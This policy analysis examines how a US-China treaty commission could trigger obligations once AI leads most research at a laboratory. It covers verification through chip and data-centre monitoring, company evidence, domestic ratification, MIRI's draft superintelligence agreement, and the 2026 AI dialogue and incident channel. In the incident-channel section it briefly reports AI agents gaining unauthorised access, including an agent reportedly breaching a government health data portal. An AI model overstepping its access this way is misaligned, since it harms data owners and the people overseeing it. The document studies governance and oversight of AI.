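The commissions set dates fairly well when they could tie them to an event. The SCC settled when a submarine's sea trials began, and the BCC settled when telemetry had to start. Automation is gradual and has no such event, so the sample treaty uses the panel's report as one. The obligations begin 30 days after the report, whatever the exact share of AI-led work is on that day. The report also contains no accusation, so a government should find it easier to accept that its laboratory has reached a threshold than that it has broken a treaty.

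This settles the date but not the judgement behind it. Even colleagues at Anthropic usually gave the same task different ratings, so a finding of 51 percent might be wrong. Waiting for a second month helps little if the raters repeat their mistake. The parties could require a larger margin, but the obligations would then start later.

### When the government that would be bound refuses

If a commission can act only by agreement, each member has a veto, and the government with the most automated laboratories would have the strongest reason to use it. This is the most serious objection, because the commissions did worst when one side had a lot to give up.

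Under default activation, the obligations start unless both governments agree to stop them, so a deadlock no longer blocks them. The Iran deal had an arrangement of this kind. Under UN Security Council Resolution 2231, a participant could complain of serious non-compliance, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025. The sanctions returned in September without the consent of Iran, Russia or China, which all rejected the step as invalid.

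The sample treaty would probably have the same weakness. An unwilling government could ignore the panel or withdraw. It would at least have to do so openly, whereas Russia could end the exchange of telemetry just by staying away from the BCC.

A default can also go wrong in the other direction, because if the panel makes a mistake, a rival that likes the result can refuse to correct it. The treaty should therefore end the obligations automatically if later assessments fall below the threshold. Binding both parties also gives the rival less reason to refuse, although a party that is behind may lose less from the obligations.

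The parties would also find it easier to agree on the criteria before anyone knows whom they will bind, as the SS-19 dispute showed. By late 2026 it was already fairly clear that American companies were likely to reach such a trigger early, so Washington would consider how every proposed number would affect those companies.

### What satellites cannot see

SALT limited launchers, which satellites can count. Satellites can also photograph a data centre and its power lines, but they can't show whether the computers inside are running research agents or answering customers' questions.

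The best reply is that the parties would use satellites to find laboratories and rely on people inside them to measure automation. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that outsiders can measure automation if a company lets them in. An American company might not give Chinese experts the same access.

An undeclared laboratory is a harder problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding one through its hardware. Frontier AI development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. Governments could trace the chips using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers, then monitor how their owners use them.

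Chip monitoring of this kind begins by separating training from inference, the running of a finished model. This distinction is useful for a treaty that limits training but less useful for an automation trigger, because an AI agent doing research is also running inference. The panel would still need interviews with the researchers and records of what the agents were asked to do. Unusual chip use could give a government grounds to raise a compliance question, much as the unexplained SA-5 signals did.

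### Evidence held by companies

American and Soviet leaders controlled the missiles they were arguing about and could order officials to explain them. But much of the evidence about AI research belongs to companies, so a government may not have the records it would need to share.

A government can require AI companies to provide the information a commission needs. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that before even an incident-reporting channel could work, both governments would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. A treaty could oblige each party to pass a law requiring companies to disclose what the commission needs. The IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants, so private ownership does not rule out international inspection.

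American arrangements in late 2026 were much weaker. Six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Those auditors might eventually collect some of the evidence a panel would want, but the companies would choose them, so China would have little reason to rely on their conclusions.

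Companies also have good reasons to keep their methods secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their proposal could leak sensitive information. The panel could leave the evidence at the laboratory and report only its finding, but the other government would then have to accept a number it could not check. The best argument for including experts from third countries is that they would make that number easier to accept.

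### Keeping up with the measurements

Twice-yearly sessions like the SCC's would be too slow for a measure that moved as sharply as Anthropic's index did in 2026.

Monthly assessments and emergency sessions would help, but the sample treaty would still be slow. If AI began leading more than half of a laboratory's work on 1 January, the panel would need figures for January and February. If the panel reported on 15 March, the obligations would take effect on 14 April. By then, AI would be leading about two-thirds of the work if its share kept rising by nearly five points a month, as it recently did on Anthropic's index.

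For the obligations to be in force when AI reaches half, the parties would need to start the process at about a third. The commissioners could not interpret "most" to mean a third, so the negotiators would have to set a lower threshold when they wrote the clause.

Emergency sessions help only if the commissioners arrive with something to offer. In the SCC, disagreements among agencies in Washington could prevent that. For a fast-moving trigger, each government would need to decide in advance who can approve a new reading within 14 days.

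### Which remedies need domestic approval

| Remedy | Where the parties adopt it | New domestic approval in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Default activation | Treaty | Not if the treaty already has it; two-thirds of the Senate to add it later |
| Panel that only advises | Commission decision | Probably none, apart from money |
| Panel whose findings take effect | Treaty | Not if the treaty already has it; two-thirds of the Senate to add it later |
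| Clearer criteria or new task weights | Commission decision | None, if substantive obligations stay the same |
| Lower threshold | Treaty amendment, unless the treaty sets a range | Two-thirds of the Senate, unless within the range |
| Emergency sessions | Commission's rules | None |
| Access to companies | National law | A statute, passed by both houses |

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and an amendment that added real obligations would presumably go back to it.

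Changing the task weights could cause disputes even though it looks technical. Moving five points from programming to experimental design might take a laboratory from 52 percent to 48. A government that had expected the obligations to apply could then say that the Commission had changed its substantive rights. The treaty could reduce this risk by limiting how much the weights can change in a year.

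The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is a precedent for delegating more than this. If its parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough to tighten the schedule for chemicals it already covers. The new schedule binds every party without another ratification, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment. An AI treaty could let the Commission choose a threshold between, say, 30 and 50 percent, so that the Senate would approve the whole range in advance. But with only two parties, a two-thirds vote would require both, so each would keep its veto over the threshold.

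American courts might also decline to enforce an international body's decisions. In 2006, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, a federal appeals court held that a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for a pesticide was not law that courts could enforce, because Congress had not made it so. The panel's report could therefore bind the United States internationally while leaving a company free to carry on, unless Congress had passed a law giving the report effect.

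### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose restrictions that would apply immediately, without an automation trigger. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops AI development before systems can automate AI research. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a measure of the total number of calculations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

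An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. The parties could change the training thresholds after the agreement took effect, and Scher and colleagues want changes to require the approval of only a few governments so that the agreement can adapt quickly. The United States and China would therefore have the final say over changes to the agreement's definitions, at least until they admitted others to the council. A small council is quicker than a large conference, but with two members it has the same deadlock problem as the SCC.

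The threshold would probably need frequent revision because better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computing. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run just under the limit after two years would achieve as much as a run with nine times the computing at the start. The same limit would then permit much more capable systems, so a council that failed to agree on a revision would in effect be loosening it.

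The agreement also depends on a qualitative term, because it restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A more efficient training method clearly falls under this restriction, but a way of running existing models more cheaply might count as a harmless saving or as a step towards automated research. A compute limit would not settle such cases, so somebody would have to decide them.

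### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The 2026 agreement between the United States and China is far more modest. Trump and Xi decided in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that in an earlier attempt in 2024, China saw the talks as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

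The new dialogue began in September 2026 during trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to hold another round in November and to create what the Chinese foreign ministry called "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of AI. China's statement called them the China-US AI Dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

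Neither government had publicly defined an incident, and the experts VOA interviewed disagreed about what would count as one. Triolo thought a likely reason for a warning was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a health database without damaging anything would meet Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's. Such a break-in is plausible, since Australia had already reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

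EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements also left open who would staff the channel and what would happen after a warning. The two countries' military hotline is a discouraging precedent. China suspended it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

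United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had set the next round of AI talks for 27 November. It is unclear whether the talks took place. Neither government seems to have announced a result or a cancellation by 4 December.

The leaders discussed AI at their meeting in Shenzhen that month. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KDLG's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a more specific understanding about military AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it was not in any written statement.

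The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. If an AI system chooses a new target during an operation that a general has already approved, the first version requires human involvement and the second may not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments still have to decide what counts as major and how much human participation is enough. "Substantial human direction" raises very similar questions, but a commission can't interpret the agreement until the governments agree on a text.

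### A standing body or a modest exchange

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US and China need to be talking regularly before an emergency. Triolo thinks an incident channel would probably need its own technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. According to aisafetychina's summary of her views, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reports and methods for testing models, but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". A panel that used an American company's task list and ratings would face that objection.

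Others expect or want much less. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in a panel discussion that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thought talks could still help both governments understand the risks. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) opposed a grand bargain and any deal in which the United States relaxes its chip export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. But it noted that China had begun to invest more in AI safety and that, according to one of Anthropic's founders, Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks had given results similar to Anthropic's.

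The sceptics are probably right about a treaty in the near term, because neither government has publicly proposed a trigger for a commission to interpret. The advocates of regular contact have the better argument about preparation, because agreeing on definitions takes time even among people who want them. At an unofficial meeting in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants worked through specific cases to better understand each other's terms for "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

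Officials could do something similar with research automation. Each side could choose twenty tasks from published AI research, and experts from both countries could rate how much human direction each had involved. The experts would not need access to any company's secrets, and no obligation would depend on their answers. If they could not agree on published work, there would be little point in asking a panel to rate confidential work under a treaty.
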